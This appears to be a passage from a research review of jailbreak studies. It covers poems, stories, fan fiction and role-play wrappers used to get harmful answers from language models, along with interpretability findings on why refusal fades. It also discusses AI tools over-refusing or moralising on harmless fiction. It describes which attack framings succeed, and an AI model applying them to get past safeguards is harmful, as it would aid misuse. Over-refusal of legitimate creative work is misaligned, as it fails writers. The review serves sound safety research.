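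## The creative pretext: poems, stories and fan fiction

A user can also put a harmful request into the form of a poem, a story or a screenplay scene. This can give the request an innocent purpose, since crime and cruelty are ordinary subjects for fiction, and it can also change the request's wording and style. Four studies published between October 2025 and June 2026 found high success rates for such attacks, but none cleanly separates these two changes.

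### Requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each was a short scene that ended in an explicit instruction. Eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six concerned cyberattacks, three the manipulation of people and three the loss of human control over AI. The researchers sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, and 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none. The paper gives no matching figure for the same 20 requests in prose, so the effect of the verse can't be determined from the 62%.

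A second, larger test compared requests in prose and in verse. It used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of harm, including hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, turned each request into a poem, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The 25 models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the requests in prose and 43.07% of those in verse.

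| Company | Success in verse | Success in prose | Verse as a multiple of prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 72.0% | 9.9% | 7.3 |
| Mistral AI | 70.7% | 21.9% | 3.2 |
| Google | 65.8% | 8.9% | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 62.2% | 6.3% | 9.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 52.2% | 6.1% | 8.6 |
| Meta | 46.5% | 8.3% | 5.6 |
| xAI | 35.0% | 11.9% | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 8.7% | 1.8% | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 5.2% | 2.1% | 2.5 |

Verse multiplied the attack success rate by about five for OpenAI's models and two and a half for Anthropic's, but the initial rates were so low that the models still refused more than nine in ten poems. The effect also varied by subject. Success rates rose from 8.07% to 52.78% for privacy requests, from 12.36% to 48.41% for defamation, and only from 11.90% to 36.54% for sexual content.

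Smaller models sometimes resisted the poems better than larger ones from the same company. The converted poems worked 6.14% of the time on GPT-5, 3.73% on GPT-5 mini and 1.47% on GPT-5 nano. On Claude Haiku 4.5, verse worked slightly less often than prose. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request behind a metaphor, in which case part of its apparent safety is due to poor comprehension.

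Three open models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) judged each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 answers, and the paper reports strong agreement with the models. All three judges were among the 25 models under test, so each graded some of its own answers, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the verse. The rules counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, even if the answer contained nothing usable. These choices applied to both prose and verse, so they probably distort the absolute rates more than the difference between the two forms.

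A more serious doubt is that the conversion may have changed the content of the prompts as well as their style. The paper concludes that "stylistic variation alone" can defeat safety mechanisms. Much of the same team later converted the same benchmark with the same model for *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), and this time they printed their instructions. They told the model, DeepSeek-R1, to disguise the original request and to have the poem ask for practical guidance. If the first study used similar instructions, its poems may have hidden their subject better than the prose did and also asked for more.

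### Literary analysis and story briefs

The same laboratory followed the poems with an attack disguised as literary criticism. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories, each with part of a harmful procedure in its plot. They then asked the model for an analysis of each story in the manner of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who divided folktales into 31 recurring plot functions. To complete the analysis, the model had to restate and expand the procedure as an element of the story.

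The average success rate was 71.3% across 26 models: the 25 from the poetry study and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which had resisted poetry best, were much more vulnerable to this attack. It succeeded 47.5% of the time against Anthropic's models and 50% against OpenAI's, compared with averages of 30% and 26% for the hand-written poems. Models that refused rarely pointed out the harmful content in the story, so the team suspects they refused more out of general caution than because they recognized the attack.

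These figures should be treated with caution. One table in the paper gives 71.3% as the result for all 40 tales, but others give it as the result for the ten that performed best, in which case it would reflect only the most successful tales. The rates for single models also don't fit 40 answers each, because every rate would then be a multiple of 2.5%, and the highest is 94%. The team predicted that the tales would work better than both direct requests and ordinary fiction but reports no rate for either. Some answers may also count as harmful partly because they repeat what the user had put into the story.

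*Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) automated the writing of story framings. Ntais, at the University of Athens, collected 529 pairs of a harmful request and a framing that had got it past GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and used them to train Mistral-7B, a small model, to write new framings. The trained model then had one attempt at each of 200 requests it had not seen. The requests succeeded 81.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B with its framings and 1.5% without them. Llama 3 8B, asked to do the same rewriting without special training, reached only 12.0%, so most of the gain came from learning which framings work.

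The same 200 prompts succeeded 79.5% of the time on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are better evidence about story framings in general than the 81.0%, because the training examples had all been selected for working on GPT-OSS-20B. Some framings were literary and cast the user as a screenwriter or novelist, but others came from game design, research or teaching.

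### Fan fiction

Fan fiction is amateur writing about characters from existing books, films and games, and its largest open archive, Archive of Our Own, sorts stories into well-defined genres. In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 12 of its genres and formats, including the coffee-shop romance, the story in letters and the screenplay. They gave GPT-5.4 mini five short extracts from a genre and had it write a request, in the same voice, for a scene whose climax contains the harmful act. They tested these requests on eight models, using 290 harmful behaviours from two standard benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

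The fan fiction prompts succeeded 73.1% of the time on average, compared with 27.8% for six existing literary and role-play templates. Because fan fiction prompts are longer than most of those templates, the team also rewrote the templates to the same length, which raised their success rate to about 35%.

One of the lengthened templates, however, did nearly as well as fan fiction. It asks for a vivid narrative and uses no fan fiction extracts, but it reached 66% on HarmBench and 72% on JailbreakBench, compared with averages of 74% and 72% for the fan fiction prompts. A long, vivid request for a scene may therefore be enough, whichever community's style it imitates.

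Luo and colleagues checked their scoring more convincingly than most. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two of four automated judges classified it that way. One member of the team then read 200 answers without seeing those classifications, and treated a story with no usable detail as a failed attack. The reader agreed with the judges on 99 of the 100 answers they had classified as harmful, but also found harmful content in 48 of the 100 they had classified as failures. This suggests the automated score was too low, although a single reader from the team is a weak check.

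The effect varied widely between models. On Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, fan fiction raised the attack success rate from 15.3% to 90.7%. The rate rose from 26.1% to 56.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but showed no clear gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it went from 53.3% to 56.7%. Six of the eight models tested were small open models, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The study also used only English and took only one answer per prompt.

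Luo and colleagues also tried a fixed four-turn conversation that sets up a scene and then asks for more detail. It succeeded 92.4% of the time with the screenplay format, the most successful of the 12 genres, but the opening request alone succeeded 89.4% of the time with that format. Across all 12 genres, the extra turns raised the success rate from 78.6% to 81.1%. Most of the difference between 73.1% and 92.4% therefore comes from picking the best format and using newly written opening prompts, and very little comes from the longer conversation.

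### Unfamiliar style or legitimate subject

Bisconti, Luo and their colleagues favour much the same explanation, a form of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. Pretraining exposes models to enormous quantities of poems, screenplays and love stories, but safety training shows them harmful requests mostly in plain, direct prose. Luo and colleagues add that their results fit this account but don't show that any genre was missing from the safety training data, which companies don't publish.

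The rival explanation is that a model may detect the dark content but comply because the story makes it acceptable. Murder, fraud and cruelty are legitimate subjects for a novel, and developers want their models to help with novels. Ntais describes a similar effect, called "context legitimization", in which a plausible setting makes the request look proper.

Some evidence favours style as the explanation. The converted poems asked for practical guidance and, as the conversion instructions required, said that the answer should not rhyme, so the user was hardly pretending to want literature. *Say It Differently* (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 tones of voice, such as fearful, curious and compassionate, and found that this raised success significantly without any story. But tone can also suggest a reason for asking. A frightened person who asks about poisons may seem to want protection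 from them, so apparent legitimacy may still explain part of the effect.

Other results support the legitimacy explanation, because they involve fiction or hypotheticals in fairly ordinary prose. Many of the prompts in *Jailbreak Mimicry* are plain briefs that give the user a job and the model a task. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven smaller open models and found that a hypothetical framing succeeded 53.4% of the time, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. That count includes partly harmful answers, though, and judges rated only 2.6% of answers across all attack types fully harmful. This is roughly what one would expect if the models answered the hypothetical but left out most of the dangerous detail.

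Results for two models tested in both the poetry study and *Jailbreak Mimicry* suggest that weakness to poems and weakness to stories are separate. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 23.3% of the converted poems and 81.0% of the story framings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 65.8% of the poems and 33.0% of the stories. A single weakness to literary writing would not easily produce these opposite rankings. This is only a hint, however, because the studies used different requests and judges, and Ntais had developed the story framings against GPT-OSS-20B.

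A third explanation is word choice. Sorokoletova and colleagues took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, removed or added one poetic device at a time, and tested the results on one open model, Qwen3-14B. Removing rhyme from the poems changed five of the 30 outcomes from unsafe to safe. Adding rhyme to the prose changed seven from safe to unsafe, but in all seven the researchers had to replace blunt words with milder synonyms to make the rhyme work. Putting harmful terms back into the poems, and taking them out of the prose, consistently changed the outcomes. They conclude that no single device matters much, and that the attack works because oddities of style accumulate and the words that usually trigger a refusal are missing.

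The same study shows that the model distinguishes poems from prose. A simple classifier could tell them apart 98.5% of the time from the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. It could correctly predict from the same patterns whether the answer would be unsafe only about two-thirds of the time. A failure to detect verse therefore can't explain the attack. A model could detect verse but lack training on harmful requests written in it, or it could treat verse as permission to answer.

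An experiment could separate style from legitimacy by varying them independently, with the harmful terms and the information requested held constant:

| | Ordinary prose | Verse or another unusual style |
|---|---|---|
| For real use | a: comparison case | b: high if unfamiliar style is the cause |
| For a story | c: high if legitimacy is the cause | d: high on either account |

If each letter stands for the success rate in its cell, b − a is the effect of style and c − a is the effect of the fictional purpose. The sum d − b − c + a shows whether the two reinforce each other. None of the studies above covers all four cells. The fan fiction prompts all belong in d because they ask for a story and imitate a genre. The converted poems come closest to b, and Ntais's screenwriting briefs come closest to c. Both succeeded far more often than plain requests, so each explanation probably holds for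 some attacks.

A simpler test would take a poem that got the model to comply and add a sentence saying that the user really intends to carry out the act. If the model complied because it treats literature as harmless, it should now refuse. If it still answers, the poetic style has probably taken the request outside what its safety training covered.

The remedy depends on the answer. Adding harmful requests in verse, dialogue and other forms to the training data can narrow gaps in style, and the gain should carry over to ordinary requests in those forms with little downside. A model that treats fiction as permission is harder to fix, because it is usually right to do so.

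### Repeat tests and newer models

Verse has not achieved such a high success rate in every test. A poetry template tested by Luo and colleagues succeeded 35.3% of the time on average across eight models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worked on 20% of the HarmBench requests and 15% of the JailbreakBench ones, whereas the converted poems in the earlier study by Bisconti and colleagues had succeeded 66.7% of the time on that model. Luo and colleagues used different judges and only a small subset of requests for Gemini, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much depends on how the verse is written. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applies the approach to Portuguese.

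Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, show that a rebuilt attack can have a very different success rate from the original. They used language models to turn published jailbreak papers into reusable instructions, from which a coding model wrote new prompts. An attack that uses a story with a happy ending was originally reported to succeed 90.4% of the time on GPT-4o, but the rebuilt version reached 79.8%. The tone-of-voice attack from *Say It Differently* rose from 28.0% to 65.5% on GPT-4o mini. Each test ran once, and the samples and judging differed from those in the original studies, so neither the original nor the rebuilt figure can be taken as the correct one.

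In November 2026 the same team reported testing 30 rebuilt attacks, including the Portuguese verse and the happy-ending story, on newer models. The overall success rate was 90.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these attacks are not literary, and a single classifier judged the answers, but the ranking resembles that of the poetry study a year earlier, with DeepSeek the most vulnerable and Anthropic the least.

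*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, provides the closest evidence on Anthropic's models from mid-2026 onwards. It tested three of them with 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks rewrote each request once with a persuasive framing, such as a role, a hypothetical or an appeal to authority. An attack counted as successful only if four of five judge models found the answer harmful.

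| Model | Persuasive framing, all attempts | Share of all adversarial prompts answered | Persuasive framing, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 91.0% | 3.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 56.1% | 0.69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 76.4% | 9.50% |

The share of prompts answered also covers a second, adaptive attack, in which an attacking model searched for better wordings. A model that declined every prompt would score perfectly on such a test, so Franco also analysed the answered prompts separately. For the adaptive attack, the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 rose from 8.5% and 5.0% to 10.1% and 9.7%, nearly removing the difference between the models. For persuasive framings, excluding unanswered prompts changed the results little, so Fable 5's resistance to them did not come only from declining to answer.

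Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the weakest against persuasion, though this may be partly because Franco used a newer attacking model for it. Fixed templates, which included DAN-style role play, imitation encyclopedia articles and encodings, worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Old role-play scripts have nearly stopped working on these models, but a framing tailored to the request sometimes still works. Franco did not test poems, and the persuasive set mixes fiction with other pretexts.

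### What refusing fiction would cost

A developer could stop most literary attacks by having the model refuse dark themes in stories and poems. Luo and colleagues argue against this because the genres they used have communities that have produced millions of stories, nearly all of them harmless. Such refusals would also hinder people writing crime novels, war poems and plays about abuse.

Existing safeguards block some harmless fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI tools help to design interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 had one of the highest average scores, but it refused four harmless creative prompts, even on repeated attempts, because a safety filter classed them as prohibited cyber content. OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for a story about an escape from a mental hospital. These cases are too few to estimate how often over-refusal happens, but they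 show that words such as "escape" or a plot about computers can be enough to trigger a refusal.

A model can also fulfil a creative request but spoil the result by moralising. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of unwelcome habits in AI creative writing, found moralising in 42% of outputs on harmless topics but only 8% of those on sensitive ones. These percentages could come from as few as 12 outputs in each group, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the moralising has little to do with how risky the topic is.

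Writers react to refusals differently. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), 22 creative writers commented on refusals of innocuous requests like those they make in their own work. Whether a refusal prompted useful reflection depended on the stage of writing, the writer's beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. These refusals were designed for a study, though, and a writer whose murder scene triggers a filter has not chosen to be refused.

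Developers' published rules leave room for dark fiction. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allows gore and other sensitive material in creative work where the context suits it, but never allows sexual content involving minors. It also says the model should withhold detailed instructions for serious harm. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using the story as cover. Both sets of rules allow a character to poison someone, and the difficulty is deciding how much the story can reveal about how to do it.

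That suggests judging the output, as Luo and colleagues also recommend. A thriller may need a convincing poisoner, but it seldom needs a working recipe for the poison. The human reader in the fan fiction study applied this distinction when counting stories without usable detail as failed attacks. GPT-4 came close to making it in some of Ntais's cybersecurity tests, where it wrote the code the story called for but left out too much for anyone to use. The distinction helps less when the text itself is harmful, as with a defamatory story about a real person, which does damage without containing any instructions.

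Checking the output can also come too late. In Ntais's tests, Llama 3 sometimes wrote a harmful answer that a separate filter then replaced with a refusal. Ntais counted these cases as successes because a user could copy the text as it appeared on the screen. Holding the answer back until the check is complete would prevent this, but users would wait longer for a response.

Other defences act on the model or the prompt. Luo and colleagues added a short safety reminder to the system prompt, which cut the success rate of their fan fiction attacks from 73.1% to 33.7% and that of the older templates from 27.8% to 8.0%. They stress that fan fiction's relative advantage grew, from about three times the older templates' rate to about six times. But the gap shrank from 45 to 26 percentage points, and the reminder stopped more than half of the fan fiction attacks that had worked before. They tested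 only harmful requests, so the reminder's effect on ordinary stories is unknown.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid that problem by training on pairs of prompts. Each pair has a harmful request in plain form, which the model already refuses, and the same request inside a jailbreak. The model learns to answer the second as it would the first. In principle, it should still write real fiction, because an ordinary request for a murder scene doesn't hide a harmful request. But the training used 100 harmful requests, which can't teach a model to tell the two apart in every case. A fair test would need to include requests for harmless stories on the same dark subjects, to see whether the model still writes them.

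## Inside a role-play jailbreak: what changes in the model

A model that answers a harmful request inside a role play may have missed the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway, and the reply looks the same either way. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) therefore examined the computation inside four open models. The models still separated harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but this separation had mostly faded by the start of the answer. Reversing this internal change often made the models refuse again.

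### How a direction can stand for a concept

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes that list through a series of processing stages, called blocks. Each block updates the list using the tokens that came before. The four models in this study have between 28 and 42 blocks, and each hidden state contains several thousand numbers. Those numbers mark a point in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a plane.

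To find how a model represents a concept, researchers often run it on two sets of prompts that differ in that concept, average the hidden states for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction pointing from one kind of prompt towards the other. How far a new prompt's hidden state lies along this direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also add the direction to the hidden states while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. They need this test because a direction can separate two sets of prompts without affecting the model's answer.

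*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to refusal. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, it found a single direction that governed whether the model refused. Adding this direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. Researchers often assumed that it also represented harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harm and refusal separately. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat systems add markers after the user's text. The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. When a model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful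 requests, but at the end of the prompt it resembled those for harmless requests that the model also answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

The team could therefore extract a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

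They then tested whether the directions do different things by asking models to reply "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request to make a cake, the reply was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm alone, because "No" is also a refusal word. When a reader raised a similar point under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly triggering refusal words.

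Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the model's refusal signal without reversing its signal for harm. Chowdhury and colleagues studied which parts of a role-play prompt do this and whether the internal change affects the model's answer.

### The design of the role-play study

The researchers took harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless version of each by hand. The harmless version keeps the topic, grammatical form and type of output but drops the harmful aim. In an invented example, a request for a fake bank email that steals passwords might be paired with a request for a bank email that warns customers about such fakes.

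Both members of each pair then went into four wrappers, which present the request as part of an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each wrapper has a persona that gives the model an identity and an assignment, a scenario that surrounds the request, and closing instructions that set the task, rules and answer format. These role plays involve work and study, so they overlap with the professional and educational pretexts in the taxonomies described earlier.

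The four models belong to three families and are small by current standards. All of them refused most AdvBench requests sent without a wrapper but answered most of the wrapped ones. The table gives the attack success rate. Each model answered each prompt once, and a judge model decided whether the answer gave real help towards a harmful aim. The figures for wrapped requests are averages over the four wrappers.

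| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 90.1% | 27.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 85.9% | 14.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1% | 92.2% | 35.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 97.3% | 25.0% | 86.0% |

A wrapper adds length, a setting and a tone, so it changes a model's hidden states in many ways unrelated to harm. To cancel most of these changes, the researchers used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper. They averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result shows how the model processes harmful requests differently from similar harmless ones.

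Let r be the contrast without a wrapper, which serves as the reference, and d the contrast with one. The researchers measured how much of the reference survives by projecting d onto r:

score = (d · r) / (r · r).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. A score of 1 means the contrast along the reference is as strong as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means no contrast remains along the reference.

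They call the score harmfulness retention when they calculate it over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when they calculate it over the markers that cue the model to begin its answer. The second name is slightly misleading, because the score measures how much of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests is still present just before the model writes its first word, rather than refusal itself.

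An invented two-dimensional example shows the calculation. If the reference at the request is (4, 0) and the wrapped contrast there is (3.6, 0.5), retention is (3.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 0) / (4 × 4) = 14.4 / 16 = 0.9. If the reference at the start of the answer is (5, 0) and the wrapped contrast there is (1, 1), transfer is (1 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 5 / 25 = 0.2. In this example, nine tenths of the contrast would remain at the request, but only a fifth at the start of the answer.

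### Harm registers at the request and fades before the answer

The results from the real models were close to this example. The researchers kept only the pairs whose harmful request the model had refused without a wrapper, then divided these pairs by whether the wrapper removed the refusal. The scores below are averages over the last quarter of each model's blocks.

| Model and benchmark | Retention, refusal removed | Transfer, refusal removed | Transfer, still refused |
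|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B, AdvBench | 0.76 | 0.07 | none refused |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B, HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.09 | none refused |

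Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". They propose that a link, the "safety relay", lets the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests influence whether it refuses.

Retention was nearly the same whether or not the model refused. For Llama on AdvBench, it was 0.80 for requests where the wrapper worked and 0.83 for those the model still refused. So a failure to register harm at the request can't explain why some attacks worked and others didn't. Transfer differed between the groups but was low in both. Even when the model refused, only 26% to 40% of the contrast remained at the start of the answer. A wrapper seems to weaken the contrast in general, and the model tends to comply when the contrast weakens most.

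A low score can mean that the contrast has become shorter, that it has turned away from the reference, or both. In the invented example, (1, 1) is about 28% as long as (5, 0) and points 45 degrees away from it. In the models, the contrast at the start of the answer had shrunk to between 17% and 42% of its original length, while at the request it kept at least 88%. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper where the researchers could compare the two groups, the contrast had shrunk more in the group whose refusal disappeared. It had also turned further away in that group in only 13 of the 20.

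Part of the difference between the two places arises because these models process text from left to right. Instructions that come after the request can't change the hidden states at the request, so those states would look intact whatever the instructions did to the answer. High retention there is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that information is lost later. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same place in both.

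Another weakness of that comparison is that some wrappers left very few refusals to study. The academic wrapper left Llama with only four on AdvBench. The researchers repeated the analysis without the smallest groups, and with a shared reference calculated from separate requests. The gap remained for all three models that had refusals to compare.

The labels are also doubtful. A keyword screen identified refusals for these three models, and it put Gemma's refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests at 52.7%. A judge model later put the rate at 98.8%, on new answers to about half as many requests. The screen may have missed refusals because it counts a long answer with enough procedural wording as compliance, even if the answer contains a refusal phrase. Gemma may therefore have refused some of the requests in the "refusal removed" group. Such mislabeling would normally shrink a difference between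 the groups, so it is unlikely to have created the gap.

In the Llama and Qwen tests, the plain prompts also came with a one-line system prompt that the wrapped prompts lacked. Gemma accepts no system prompt, so this difference doesn't affect its results, which show the same pattern.

The researchers found the pattern in three further tests. When Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before answering, the wrappers still succeeded on 91.1% of AdvBench requests. In Llama 3.1 70B, the one wrapper they tried raised the success rate from 2.5% to 34.2%, and where it succeeded, retention was 0.74 and transfer was 0.07. When a program wrote the role-play prompts for three of the smaller models, retention was at least 0.88 and transfer was below 0.09 in successful attacks. The attack was much less effective on the 70B Llama, which still refused 64.8% of the wrapped requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8B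 model under the same wrapper.

### The parts of the wrapper depend on each other

The researchers tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions to see which parts of a wrapper matter. The request and the wording of the remaining parts stayed the same. The table shows results averaged across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers. "Other" covers safe discussion, irrelevant replies and fragments.

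| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

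Used alone, the three parts raised the rate of harmful answers by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points. The full wrapper raised the rate to 80.2%, compared with about 35% if the separate effects had added up. Adding the scenario raised the rate by 5.4 points for a plain request and by 39.4 points for one that already had closing instructions.

The size of this interaction is the rate with both parts, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the rate with neither: 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0 points. With Qwen3 included, it is 35.0. When a persona is present, the interaction disappears or turns slightly negative, at −9.2 points for the four models. This is probably because the scenario and the closing instructions can then each add about 33 points alone, which leaves less for the combination to add.

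A wrapper that combined a scenario with closing instructions had almost the same refusal rate as one that combined a persona with a scenario, but the first led to harmful answers 65.8% of the time and the second only 50.5%. A model that doesn't refuse won't always give a harmful answer, so a study that counts only refusals would rate these two wrappers as about equally dangerous.

The exact figures depend on a judge model that marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, including 8,001 it had counted as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would still each increase harmful answers when the other was present, but the interaction between them could disappear.

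Given this result, the combination of pretexts in the marketing prompt from Sydney may well have mattered more than any one of them. Developers who test a model against a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions one at a time could also greatly underestimate its weakness to all three together.

### Reversing the change restores refusal

The scores for retention and transfer show only that internal changes accompany a successful attack. To test whether the hidden states at the start of the answer affect the outcome, the researchers changed them directly, without changing the prompt. They subtracted the wrapped contrast, d, from the plain contrast, r, and added the result to the hidden states of wrapped harmful requests. In the invented example, this repair would be (5, 0) − (1, 1) = (4, −1), and adding it to the wrapped contrast restores the plain one.

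The repair restored refusals for many of the requests that a wrapper had got past the model. With the best settings, Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them, under every wrapper and on both benchmarks. Gemma 2 refused between 76% and 100%, and Qwen2.5 between 71% and 100%. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, the repair raised its refusal rate by 99 percentage points or more under two wrappers but by only 0.2 points under the military one.

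These are the best results from a search over many blocks and strengths, and the researchers built and tested the repair on the same requests. The best settings added 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference, which pushed the model past its state without the wrapper. A push that large might make the model refuse almost anything, as adding the refusal direction does.

A stricter test used some requests to design the edits and others to measure their effects. The researchers calculated the average change that one part of the wrapper causes in the hidden states at the start of the answer, then moved the hidden states in the opposite direction. They applied the same edit to the matched harmless requests. The table shows, in percentage points, the results of reversing the scenario's effect in prompts with closing instructions but no persona.

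| Model | Harmful answers | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The edit reduced harmful answers in all four models, which supports the claim that these hidden states influence refusal better than the repair does. The evidence is not completely independent, because 230 of the 258 test requests had already appeared in earlier analyses of Llama. The last column shows that the edit would make a poor defence. In Gemma, it increased refusal of harmless requests more than refusal of harmful ones.

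When the prompt included a persona, the same kind of edit still cut Gemma's harmful answers by 68.1 points and Llama's by 14.1, but had no measurable effect on Qwen3's. The effect of an edit therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, much as the effect of the text itself does.

The team looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B responsible. Each block of the network contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Replacing the output of three attention heads with the output they gave when the scenario was missing from the prompt reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the most effective replacement was in a feed-forward module and reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points. Replacing the output of randomly chosen groups of heads did not produce reductions of this size.

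Replacing these outputs raised refusal of harmless requests by less than one point. This is limited evidence that the change is far more selective, because the model gave few useful answers to those wrapped harmless requests to begin with. Before the change, only 14.3% of the answers were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. A company could not easily copy the method, since it requires running the same request without the scenario, and a deployed system would first have to work out which part of a message is the scenario.

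These tests show that particular hidden states and components influence refusal. As the researchers acknowledge, the tests do not show that the wrapper works by lowering refusal transfer, nor do they trace a route from the request to the answer. Attempts to find such a route in Llama gave no clear result. A test of what the three heads respond to was also inconclusive, because its outcome changed with the wording of the instructions.

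### What this adds to the explanations of jailbreaks

Shallow safety alignment is the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. It does not explain why a model given a pretext begins to comply at all. The relay study found a relevant change just before the first token. By then, the contrast that normally accompanies refusal is already weak, so the model can start a harmful answer without anyone supplying its opening words.

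These wrappers stated the request openly, and the models' hidden states still reflected its harmfulness. The findings therefore also count against the idea that role play works by hiding the harm from the model. Chowdhury and colleagues cite related work by Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), who found that models in a role play can acknowledge the risks in their written reasoning and still comply. The study did not test poems and metaphors that avoid the usual harmful words, which may work differently.

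Wei and colleagues' two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, both remain possible. Either could weaken the harm signal's effect on the answer while leaving the signal at the request intact.

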